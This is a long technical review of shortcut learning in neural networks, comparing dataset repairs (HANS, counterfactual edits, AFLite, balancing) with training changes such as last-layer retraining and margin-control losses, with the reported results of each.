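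The test is also easy to misuse for comparing datasets. *ToMATO* (2025), a benchmark of whether language models can infer what characters think and feel, reports that 1.16% of the words in its answer options are biased, compared with 3.34% to 6.04% in three other benchmarks. But it counts a word as biased if its z-score is above 1.96 or below -1.96, and about 5% of common words would meet that criterion by chance. The percentages also depend on how often the words occur, so a dataset with a lower percentage isn't necessarily less biased.

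### Uninformative words and irrelevant words

A word can be informative about a label without affecting it. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, imagines reviewers who like pizza and dislike sushi. "Pizza" then predicts a positive review, but changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" leaves the review positive. A correlation like this is what people usually mean by "spurious", and it would not hold among reviewers with other tastes.

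The reverse can also happen. Consider four phrases that occur equally often:

| | "great" | "disappointing" |
|---|---|---|
| "was" | positive | negative |
| "wasn't" | negative | positive |

Each word appears in one positive and one negative phrase, so no word predicts the label on its own, and the phrases meet Gardner and colleagues' standard. Yet changing any one word reverses the label. Each word is relevant to the label but uninformative by itself, like each of the two inputs in the XOR task.

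Anyone can measure informativeness by counting words. Relevance depends on what would happen if a word were different, which takes knowledge of the task. Eisenstein concludes that no meaningful definition of spuriousness can do without such knowledge. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that in language tasks the label often does depend partly on the suspect feature, so a model should not simply ignore it. (For a related reason, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, warn that balancing every combination of words would leave nothing to learn.)

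Neither criterion explains why researchers worry when a model treats "nobody" as a sign of contradiction. In the table, "wasn't" and "disappointing" have the same statistical and causal status. Anyone who lets a model associate "disappointing" with bad reviews but objects when it does the same with "wasn't" needs a separate justification.

### Definitions that decide the dispute

Some formal definitions of shortcut learning determine in advance which causes are possible. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) requires the spurious feature to add information about the label beyond the core feature in training, but none in deployment. On Waterbirds, the bird determines the label, so the background adds no information, and a network that relies on it would not count as learning a shortcut. This definition excludes every case where the core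 feature perfectly predicts the label, including Puli and colleagues' main evidence that the training objective is to blame.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, lean toward the opposite view. They require a core feature to match the label on every input, and they call a feature a shortcut if the model mistakenly relies on it more than on the core feature. They prove that if a core feature exists and a model gets some but not all answers right, the model has a shortcut feature. By that standard, a network that errs only because training stopped too early has also learned a shortcut.

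*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that follow language instructions, also defines shortcuts by reliance. A robot takes a shortcut if it follows a visual cue that accompanied the instruction in training instead of the instruction itself. The definition sets no minimum for how reliable the intended information must be.

| Definition | Outline right 90% of the time, grass 95% | Bird always decides the label, background right 95% |
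|---|---|---|
| Tanaka and colleagues | Grass is a spurious feature | Background is not a spurious feature |
| Li and colleagues | Outline is not a core feature | Shortcut if the network relies on the background |
| *When Listening Becomes Easier* | Shortcut if the network relies on grass | Shortcut if the network relies on the background |

Defining shortcuts by reliance is better for studying their causes, because the definition covers both kinds of case without assuming what produced them. But it makes a shortcut a property of a trained model. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of image classifiers, does this explicitly, calling a correlated feature spurious only if the classifier treats it as part of the class.

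### When designers agree on the rule

People could reasonably want different things in the cases of the angler and the word "amazing", but often they want the same thing. Nobody who builds a cow detector wants a grass detector, and even with that agreed, we can still ask why the network learned to detect grass.

Li and colleagues show that the cue a network relies on can change while the intended task stays the same. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour correlated with the label, which was whether the digit was below five. The network learned colour first and later came to rely mainly on the digit. Adding random noise to the pictures increased its reliance on colour, while using fewer examples per training step reduced it.

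Tanaka and colleagues go further by using a task whose intended rule they can state mathematically. Their model predicts which of two optimisation algorithms will do better at finding a function's lowest point. Both algorithms use only the order of the function's values, so stretching the values without changing their order cannot affect which one does better. The model explained 85% of the variation in the results on ordinary test functions but only 23% on stretched versions, although the right answers were identical.

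A defender of the third view can say that the researchers knew the rule but had not specified it for the model. They then specified it in two ways. When they gave the model only the ranks of the values, it explained 66% of the variation on both sets of functions. When they kept the values but added stretched functions to the training data, it explained at least 53% on the stretched test functions. The missing specification explains why the model could use the size of the values, but not why it did, and the researchers could supply that specification only by changing the model's input or its training data.

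## What happened when datasets were rebuilt or rebalanced

If datasets are the main cause of shortcut learning, repairing a dataset should stop the same network, trained in the same way, from relying on the shortcut. Researchers have tried adding, editing, pairing and deleting examples. Reliance on the targeted cue usually fell, sometimes by a lot, but it rarely vanished. The three views of the cause explain the remaining reliance differently.

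### Adding counterexamples

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MultiNLI answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. If the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor", that answer is correct for the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor" but wrong for "The doctor paid the actor".

Training on MultiNLI does little to discourage the rule, because 2,158 training examples support it and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, such as "I don't care" and "I care", so a model can handle them by learning a separate rule about negation. That leaves 128 counterexamples in a training set of 392,702.

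McCoy and colleagues then built HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, but the hypothesis follows in only half of the pairs. HANS also tests for two narrower rules. Under the first, a premise implies any unbroken stretch of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". Under the second, a premise implies any complete clause it contains, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept".

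BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. On the HANS pairs where the three rules give the wrong answer, it scored 16%, 4% and 16%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Three other models scored at most 11%. Online workers averaged 76% on HANS and did about equally well whether or not the hypothesis followed from the premise, so they were probably not using these rules.

The researchers next added 30,000 new examples from the same templates to the training set, about 8% of its original size. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MultiNLI accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. The architecture and the loss had not changed, so this is strong evidence that BERT had learned the rule from the original data, or at least that the data had not prevented BERT from using it.

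However, BERT could have memorised the templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues withheld some templates from the added examples and tested BERT on those:

| Withheld premise and hypothesis | Does it follow? | Accuracy with MultiNLI alone | Accuracy with the other templates added |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | No | 0% | 100% |
| "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" / "The banker ran" | Yes | 100% | 3% |
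| "The authors were supported by the tourists" / "The tourists supported the authors" | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | No | 0% | 0% |

BERT learned from the other templates that a hypothesis doesn't follow just because it reuses the premise's words, but it also picked up new shortcuts. When the researchers withheld passive sentences that entail their hypothesis, the passives left in the training set were ones that don't, and BERT apparently learned to predict non-entailment whenever the premise was passive. When they withheld the non-entailing passives instead, it predicted entailment.

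The added examples also helped on a separate test of comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". Accuracy on pairs where the hypothesis didn't follow from the premise rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

Architecture also mattered. A model called DA scored only 26% on the basic overlap cases even after training on the extra examples, because it ignores word order and so cannot tell who did what to whom. Other tests suggest that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues attribute its failures largely to the training data, which lacked examples of how to apply that information to inference.

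### Editing examples to reverse their labels

Researchers can ask people to edit existing examples instead of writing new ones. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online workers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa, changing as little as possible. An edited review of a horror film still contains the word "horror" but has the opposite label. If the training set includes both versions of every review, any word the editors left unchanged occurs equally often with each label.

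A simple linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews scored 80.0% on new original reviews but 51.0%, about chance, on edited ones. After training on both kinds, it scored 83.7% on the originals and 87.3% on the edited reviews. It also no longer used "horror" as evidence of a bad review or "romantic" as evidence of a good one.

The improvement on edited reviews is not surprising, because the same workers had edited the training and test reviews. A fairer test uses text from elsewhere and compares the edited set with an equally large set of ordinary reviews. BERT passed it:

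| Test set | Trained on 3,400 original reviews | Trained on 1,700 originals and their edits |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The same method was less successful with natural language inference. Kaushik and colleagues had workers edit premises and hypotheses from SNLI, which made the label much harder to predict from the hypothesis alone. But in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT pre-trained on more text, did no better on MultiNLI when trained on those examples than when trained on an equal number of ordinary ones. The edited data made RoBERTa worse on test pairs with an irrelevant negation added, and its accuracy stayed below 3% on examples like those in HANS.

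One reason is that edited examples repeat most of the original text. The edited training set of 8,300 pairs had about 42,500 different four-word sequences, while the ordinary set of the same size had about 60,200. Writing a new example takes about as long as editing an old one, so Huang and colleagues see no obvious value in collecting edits this way for training.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, identify a more basic problem, which is that edited pairs can teach a model to ignore words that affect the label. Suppose the premise describes two children eating a pizza and the hypothesis says that two children are eating. An editor can create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Because the number of children stays the same, the pair teaches a model to ignore the number, just as the edited film reviews teach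 it to ignore "horror". But changing "two" to "three" would also have reversed the label.

Editing an example to change its label removes the predictive value of every feature the editor leaves unchanged, including core features. Joshi and He prove for a linear model that editing all the core features gives the ideal weights, but editing too few can be worse than editing none. In their experiments, RoBERTa trained on examples with inserted words scored 79.3% on new insertions, compared with 74.9% after training on ordinary examples. On test examples where editors had changed a negation instead, the model trained on insertions scored 55.0%, compared with 69.3% for the one trained on ordinary examples.

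The edits also made "no" and "not" even stronger signs of contradiction, because workers who had to create a contradiction often added a negation. On MultiNLI examples where a negation word was misleading, training on edited data lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 55.7%. This partly supports the dataset view, since the model relied on the cue more when it became stronger in the data. It also shows that a dataset is hard to fix when the people editing it share the habits that caused the problem.

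More varied edits seem to help. When Joshi and He included more kinds of edit without increasing the number of examples, accuracy on MultiNLI rose. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, used a language model to make larger, more varied changes to reviews, and in some settings these worked better than people's minimal edits. Variety may also explain why editing helped with sentiment, since reversing a review's sentiment usually takes several different changes, while changing one word can reverse an inference.

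### Filtering out the easy examples

Editors can only break the cues that they think of. *WinoGrande* (2019), a test of common sense, introduced an automatic alternative called AFLite, which deletes examples that are too easy to predict. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it more widely. It works like this:

1. Train a network on a small part of the dataset, such as a tenth, and set that part aside. Use the network to turn each remaining example into a list of features.
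2. Split the remaining examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier, usually a linear one, on one part and use it to label the other.
3. Give each example a score, which is the share of these classifiers that labelled it correctly without having trained on it.
4. Delete a batch of the highest-scoring examples, then repeat until few examples score above a chosen threshold.

Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to reduce SNLI from 550,000 examples to 182,000 and trained a large version of RoBERTa on the result. This is how it did on HANS where word overlap gives the wrong answer:

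| Training set | Any overlap | Unbroken stretch | Complete clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 550,000 examples | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random 182,000 | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Filtered 182,000 | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

Filtering clearly beat random deletion and even did better than using all the data, but two of the three scores were still below chance. Filtering added no counterexamples, so the model still couldn't learn anything about clauses that was missing from SNLI.

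The results for images were weaker. The researchers filtered ImageNet down to 40% of its pictures and tested networks on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs. A network trained on the filtered set had an accuracy of 10.4%, which was better than the 8.5% from a random set of the same size but far below the 20.6% from all of ImageNet.

Le Bras and colleagues also report that, with more aggressive filtering, RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI fell from 92.6% to 62.6%, and they argue that the original score overstated the model's ability. Much of this drop is a direct result of the filtering, because AFLite deletes examples that models classify easily. People's accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so some of the deleted examples were probably just easy. AFLite can't distinguish easy examples from ones with shortcuts, so if a core feature were the simplest feature to extract, AFLite would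 delete the examples that showed it most clearly.

### Two pictures for every question

In visual question answering, a program receives a picture and a question about it. Goyal, Khot and colleagues found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) that programs could often answer correctly without using the picture. In the standard dataset, VQA, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is". For questions beginning "Do you see a", always answering "yes" scored 87%, because people wrote the questions while looking at the picture and tended to ask about things in it.

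To fix this, the researchers showed workers a question, its picture and 24 similar pictures, and asked them to choose a similar picture that would change the answer. A program that ignores the picture gives the same answer both times, so it gets at least one wrong. The new dataset, VQA v2, was about twice as large as the original.

| Training data | Test data | Question alone | Best model that also saw the picture |
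|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 48.2% | 60.4% |
| Original | Paired | 41.4% | 54.2% |
| Paired, about the original size | Paired | 41.5% | 56.1% |
| Paired, full size | Paired | 43.0% | 59.1% |

Both kinds of model did worse on the paired test, as expected if they had been guessing from the question. At equal size, training on pairs added only 1.9 points for the best model, and doubling the number of pairs added another 3.1. So more of the recovery came from adding data than from balancing it.

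Even with perfect pairs, a program that ignores the picture could get about half the answers right. The 43.0% for the question alone is therefore not necessarily evidence of a large leftover shortcut, even though always answering "yes" scores only 24.0%. A program can legitimately use the question to narrow down the possible answers, for example by ruling out "yes" and "blue" when the question is about sport.

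But some of the old correlation survived. For 22% of the questions, workers could not find a suitable second picture. Pictures of bananas that are not yellow are rare because the colour of bananas, like the link between BRAF mutations and MSI, is a fact about the world. There may also be no photograph in the collection for which the answer to "Is the woman flying?" is "yes". Goyal and colleagues suggest that showing workers more pictures would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. In about 9% of questions, a second group of workers gave the new picture the same answer as the old one.

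### Balancing groups of pictures

Researchers often balance photograph datasets across the groups formed by label and shortcut. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) made each label occur equally often with men and women, but their models' predictions were still biased by gender. One possible reason is that labels cover only part of what a picture shows, so unlabelled objects or clothing could still connect an activity with a gender.

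Zhiheng Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, studied images containing several shortcuts and found that reducing a network's reliance on one could increase its reliance on another. Gradient starvation would predict this, because removing one shortcut lets the network learn the others more strongly.

When the relevant groups are known, however, balancing works well. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that it matched much more complicated methods on common benchmarks. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, provide a recent comparison on four image datasets. These are the worst-group accuracies after standard training, with classes weighted equally unless the table says otherwise:

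| Training pictures | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| All, with groups balanced | 90.0% | 81.5% | 75.7% | 74.5% |
| Random 10% | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| 10%, with groups balanced | 92.7% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |
| 10%, chosen by their method | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

On Waterbirds, training on a balanced tenth of the training set, about 480 pictures, gave a worst-group accuracy 11.5 points higher than training on the full set. Deleting data was enough to produce this gain, which supports the dataset view. But the dataset alone can't explain it, because the full set contained the same 480 pictures, and the additional ones that made the network do worse were correctly labelled. Standard training must have made poor use of the data. This is consistent with Nagarajan and colleagues' theory,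 which predicts that deleting majority examples can change the solution.

The unbalanced network's greater reliance on the background did not improve its average accuracy, even though the background might have helped with birds it could not reliably identify. That network, trained on all the pictures, averaged 98.0%, compared with 93.7% for the one trained on the balanced tenth. But balancing the groups while keeping all the pictures gave an average of 98.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 90.0%.

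### Choosing examples without group labels

Balancing groups requires someone to label the background of every picture. Fazla and Hashemi's method is meant to find the useful examples without such labels. It first trains a network that gives increasing weight to the examples it already classifies easily, so that it learns mainly the shortcut. It then freezes that network and trains another alongside it, adding the logarithm of the first network's output to the second's. The second network gains little from repeating what the first has learned, so it has to learn something else.

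For each picture, the method records each network's average loss over training, a measure that earlier work had linked to memorisation. A high loss in the first network suggests that the shortcut fails on that picture. The method keeps those pictures first, then fills the remaining places with pictures on which the shortcut works, chosen to range from easy to hard for the second network.

Simpler ways of choosing which pictures to keep were unreliable. One common score, EL2N, measures how wrong a network is about each example early in training. Keeping the 10% of pictures with the highest scores gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds but 28.5% on UrbanCars-B. Keeping the 10% with the lowest scores gave 39.9% on Waterbirds and zero on the coloured digits. Fazla and Hashemi argue that such scores depend mostly on whether the shortcut works, and little on how hard the core feature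 is to recognise.

Their theory explains why. In a simplified model, let α be the share of examples on which the shortcut is right, and let βˢ and βᶜ be the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature. Early in training, the shortcut dominates the network's answers if

βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ.

With α = 0.95, a shortcut meets the condition if it is more than about 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. With α = 0.5, the left side is zero, so no shortcut can meet it, however strong. The factor 2α − 1 also appears in Nagarajan and colleagues' statistical skew. The condition depends on both the data and the learner, since α describes the dataset and the strengths depend on how easily the network learns each feature.

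Fazla and Hashemi cite *Severing spurious correlations with data pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025), which found that a small number of examples with an easy shortcut and a difficult core feature were enough to make a network depend mainly on the shortcut. A dataset could therefore need less repair than its overall correlation suggests, if someone can find the right examples to delete.

Methods like this still require someone to specify the task. They assume that whatever a network learns first is the shortcut. If the core feature were easier to learn, the same procedure would try to suppress it.

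### Can a dataset be balanced completely?

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing cannot fully solve the problem. They start with four phrases, similar to Eisenstein's, in which no single word predicts the label: "very good", "not bad", "very bad" and "not good". Balancing single words moves the shortcut to pairs of words, so a model can memorise the four phrases instead of learning what "not" does. A model that has memorised "very good" as positive will get "not very good" wrong.

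Balancing pairs of words as well, and then longer combinations, would remove more shortcuts. But if the balancing covers combinations as long as the longest text in the dataset, every text occurs equally often with each label, and there is nothing left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether balancing up to some intermediate length would remove every shortcut and still leave enough to learn from.

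They illustrate the danger with the XOR task. To balance the pairs, they add a copy of each example with an extra symbol and the opposite label, and they conclude that no model could learn from the result. But a model could still learn the task, because the extra symbol reverses the answer, so the two original inputs and the symbol together determine every label. Balancing the pairs only makes the task harder, since the label now depends on three inputs instead of two.

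The argument about the longest text is valid, but it describes a dataset that nobody would build, in which identical texts have contradictory labels. A dataset builder can balance "nobody" and "cat" without balancing "not good". This requires judging which combinations carry meaning, which no balancing algorithm can do. That limits automatic methods such as AFLite, but it does not show that balancing is a lost battle. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves accept that balancing removes some shortcuts and improves generalisation.

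They also describe an arms race in which builders filter a dataset until current models do badly, and larger models then solve it within a year or two. Accuracy rose from 47% to 93% on HellaSWAG, a filtered test of common sense, and from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande. They attribute these gains to models finding ever subtler correlations. That may be partly right, but the scores don't show it, because a model that had become better at the intended task would also score higher.

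Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that some of these correlations are worth learning. A person asked who the president of the United States is assumes the question is about the present, although it could be about 2019 or a television series. A perfectly balanced dataset would remove such default assumptions. The reply is that a default is useful only if the model drops it when the context requires, and that the model learns to do so from examples that contradict the default. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, where they agree that a model should have no default.

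They would rather give models more context and let them decline to answer. For example, they gave a sentiment classifier a sentence whose writer was greatly surprised that a film differed from expectations. It is unclear from the sentence whether the surprise was pleasant. The classifier had only two labels and no option to abstain, and it called the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence, apparently because of the words "great" and "surprise".

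### Why repairs only partly work

If a network trained on a repaired dataset still takes shortcuts, there are three likely explanations, each calling for a different remedy. The repair may have missed a spurious cue, the dataset may still contain too few counterexamples, or the network may tend to rely on the cue even when the data contain enough evidence against it.

If the repair missed a cue, the network's mistakes should follow that cue instead of the one that was fixed. BERT's errors on passive sentences fit this pattern, as do the negation words that became more informative when workers edited SNLI. Wang and colleagues' result may be another case, but they would need labels for the remaining cues to confirm it. This explanation is the most favourable to the dataset view, but even if it is right, dataset builders can't know when they have found the last cue.

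If the problem is a shortage of counterexamples, adding more should help. BERT went from mostly failing HANS to perfect scores after researchers added 30,000 training examples, half of which contradicted the overlap rules. The proportion of counterexamples also matters. The full Waterbirds training set has only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, and a subset can't contain more, but networks did better when trained on a balanced tenth of the data because those pictures made up a larger share of it. Standard training averages the loss over all examples, so counterexamples have little influence when the majority far outnumbers them.

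Researchers can train different learners on the same data to test whether reliance on a cue comes from the learner. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used a language model to propose shortcuts in MultiNLI, each written as a short program that checks a sentence pair for the pattern. They kept the patterns that were statistically linked to a label, then edited examples to remove each pattern without changing the meaning. If the edit lowered a classifier's confidence in the associated label, the classifier had been using the pattern.

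BERT used nine of the ten patterns tested, and RoBERTa used six. RoBERTa ignored cues for contradiction that BERT relied on, although both had trained on the same examples, so a correlation in the data was not enough to make a network use it. On a sentiment task, the classifier didn't use some patterns that were correlated with the labels, and balancing the data on those patterns didn't help. Balancing on the patterns that BERT or RoBERTa did use, and retraining only the last layer, raised HANS accuracy by up to 12.6 points.

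Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learner. RoBERTa's architecture is similar to BERT's, and the main difference is that RoBERTa was pre-trained longer and on much more text. The apparent difference between the two learners may therefore come from data they saw before MultiNLI.

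## What happened when the training changed and the dataset did not

If shortcut learning comes mainly from how networks learn, a network that learns differently should avoid the shortcut on the same data. This is hard to test because many well-known remedies also add information that standard training lacks, such as a label for each picture's background or a small balanced sample. It also matters whether a network that relies on the background never learned to recognise the bird, or recognises it but gives that evidence too little weight.

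### Recognising the bird without relying on it

Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by putting the birds on a plain grey background. Their network trained without any mismatched backgrounds scored 94% on these pictures, almost the same as the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced backgrounds. The first network had scored only 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test pictures. It could recognise the birds, but a conflicting background often led it to the wrong answer.

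That network had already trained on ImageNet, so the researchers also trained networks from scratch. They used pictures like those from the experiments on simplicity bias. Each picture had a handwritten zero or one above the core feature, which was another digit, a piece of clothing or a vehicle. When the top digit always matched the label, the networks again relied entirely on it. A simple classifier trained on the networks' internal features could still recover the second digit or the clothing, but not the vehicle. When the top digit matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, the classifier could recover all three.

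These results led to a method called last-layer retraining:

1. Train a network on the biased data in the standard way.
2. Discard its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a score for each label, and freeze everything before it.
3. Take a small sample that the network has not trained on, with equally many examples from each group, and compute their features.
4. Fit a new last layer to those features, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.

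Kirichenko and colleagues tried it on four datasets. One was CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic online comments and the shortcut is the mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
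| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages fell because they give most weight to the majority groups, where the shortcut helps. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the worst-group results were about as good as those from training on the worst group's loss, which used more group labels.

### Where the features came from

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used last-layer retraining to compare the features that different training methods produce. On Waterbirds, standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.8%, and training on the worst group's loss reached 90.6%. After they retrained the last layer of both networks, the scores were 91.1% and 90.0%. No specialised method kept an advantage of more than one or two points on any of their datasets. Such methods seem mainly to change how much the last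 layer relies on each feature.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had a similar effect. On CelebA, training without it gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining, about five points below the best setting, but the highest after retraining.

But this doesn't show that the networks learned their features from the biased data. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet but not on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with a new last layer, compared with 92.9% for one also trained on Waterbirds. A larger network, trained on a bigger version of ImageNet whose labels include many of the same bird species, scored 94.0% without training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. So the Waterbirds results mostly show that biased training doesn't destroy features a network already has. CelebA is better evidence that networks learn core features from biased data, because training on it improved the features of every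 network tested.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. In the training set, 46% of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones did. The researchers had to paste patches into pictures of malignant lesions to test that combination.

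| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Benign with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Benign without patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Malignant without patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant with pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The worst group's 21-point improvement may have little to do with patches. Before retraining, the network missed about as many cancers without a patch as with one. It more likely missed them because the training set had 14,445 benign lesions and only 1,914 malignant ones, so "benign" was usually the safer guess. The balanced sample removed that imbalance too, which would also explain why accuracy on benign lesions without patches fell. The 98.6% is suspiciously high, possibly because the new last layer learned to recognise pasted patches.

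Le and colleagues also looked at which parts of a picture activated individual units. Some of the units that the new last layer still used responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. The researchers caution that their activation maps may be inaccurate. A new last layer can't separate two kinds of evidence that a single unit mixes. In Qiu and colleagues' networks, the two features had largely separate units, and retraining worked mainly by reducing the weights on the shortcut's units.

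### What the balanced sample contributes

Last-layer retraining changes both the procedure and the data, so its success alone doesn't show which change matters. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) seemed to show that the procedure was enough. It reported that retraining the last layer on a held-out part of the training set, without balancing its groups, could substantially improve worst-group accuracy. If so, a second round of training would fix much of the problem with no new information about the shortcut.

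Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to explain this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They found no strong evidence that, by the time training normally stops, all the pictures of a class have nearly identical features dominated by the majority group. They had first suspected that this happens during training and that held-out pictures are unaffected. The size of the smallest margin was also a poor guide to accuracy, though they had expected the new last layer to benefit from maximising it.

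They then varied the number of minority examples per majority example, from 0.05 to 1, separately in the training set and the held-out sample. They kept the total amount of data constant and also trained the standard network on the held-out examples, so that neither method had more data. Retraining generally beat standard training only when the held-out sample was better balanced than the training set, and it did worse when the sample was less balanced. When both had the benchmark's ordinary imbalance and they did not balance the classes, retraining gave no clear improvement on any of the four datasets.

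The earlier successes therefore probably came from hidden balancing of the held-out data. For Waterbirds, the held-out pictures came from the validation set (set aside for choosing settings), which is better balanced than the training set. Another method, automatic feature reweighting, weights each held-out example in proportion to e^(−γp), where p is the probability that the first network gave to the correct label and γ is a setting. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. The first network does badly on minority examples, so this weighting balances the groups without needing group labels.

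This makes last-layer retraining better evidence for the dataset view than it first appears. With the same frozen features and fitting procedure, the last layer relies on either the bird or the background, depending on the balance of the sample. But the learner still matters. Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining the layer with pictures the network had already trained on worked significantly less well than using held-out ones, as one would expect if the network had memorised its training pictures.

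### Making the margins equal

Puli and colleagues changed the loss but kept the dataset the same. Unlike cross-entropy, their margin-control losses fall only until an example reaches a chosen margin, then rise. This pushes all examples towards the same margin, which discourages reliance on a shortcut that raises some margins and lowers others.

One version adds λf(x)² to the cross-entropy, where f(x) is the network's signed output. With λ = 0.1, the loss on an example is lowest at a margin of about 1.2. Another version multiplies the margin m by 1/(1 + e^(m/T)) before computing the cross-entropy, where T is a setting. That product is largest when m is about 1.28T, so the loss rises if the margin grows further.

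Puli and colleagues compared four such losses with standard training and two specialised methods. Just Train Twice trains one network, then trains another with extra weight on the examples that the first found hard. Correct-n-Contrast also uses a first network to guess the groups, then trains a second to give similar features to examples that share a label but come from different guessed groups. The researchers chose each method's settings either by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires shortcut labels, or by accuracy averaged over the classes, which does not. These are the worst-group accuracies on the test set, averaged over two runs:

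| Method | Waterbirds, shortcut labels | Waterbirds, none | CelebA, shortcut labels | CelebA, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 70.8% | 69.1% | 72.8% | 57.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7% | 71.7% | 75.2% | 53.3% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 68.0% | 60.0% | 81.1% | 67.8% |
| Margin control (range of four) | 75.9–80.5% | 74.5–78.7% | 79.4–82.8% | 70.3–76.7% |

Without shortcut labels, every margin-control loss beat every other method on both datasets and on CivilComments. This is some of the best evidence that the training objective contributes to shortcut learning, because the training images were the same throughout.

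The Waterbirds result involved more outside help than it appears to. Half of the birds of each kind in the validation set are on the "wrong" background, so choosing settings by ordinary accuracy already favours networks that ignore the background. That may be why removing the shortcut labels did so little harm there. CelebA's validation set is as skewed as its training set, and standard training did 15 points worse on it without the labels. Margin control still helped on CelebA, but its settings differed between the two classes, so some of the gain may have come from correcting for the rarity of blond hair.

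### Learning rate, penalties and model size

On CelebA, Puli and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy with standard training varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the strength of weight decay. The best combination used large values of both. The best network came from the 13th pass through the data, when the loss was around 0.4 on both majority and minority examples, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.7. Puli and colleagues suggest that large, unstable steps imitate margin control by keeping the margins from growing. The loss curves fit this explanation but don't prove it, and finding the best combination required shortcut labels.

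Penalties on large weights can also increase reliance on a shortcut. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analysed linear models that predict a number from a core feature and a shortcut correlated with it. The number depends only on the core feature, plus some noise. With more examples than weights and no penalty, the model on average doesn't rely on the shortcut.

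Adding a penalty changes this, because two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large one. Suppose the core feature and the shortcut are single numbers, each with variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and their correct weights are 1 and 0. With plenty of data, a penalty of 0.1 gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.23. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the shortcut. Tuning the penalty in the usual way therefore produces a model that uses the shortcut.

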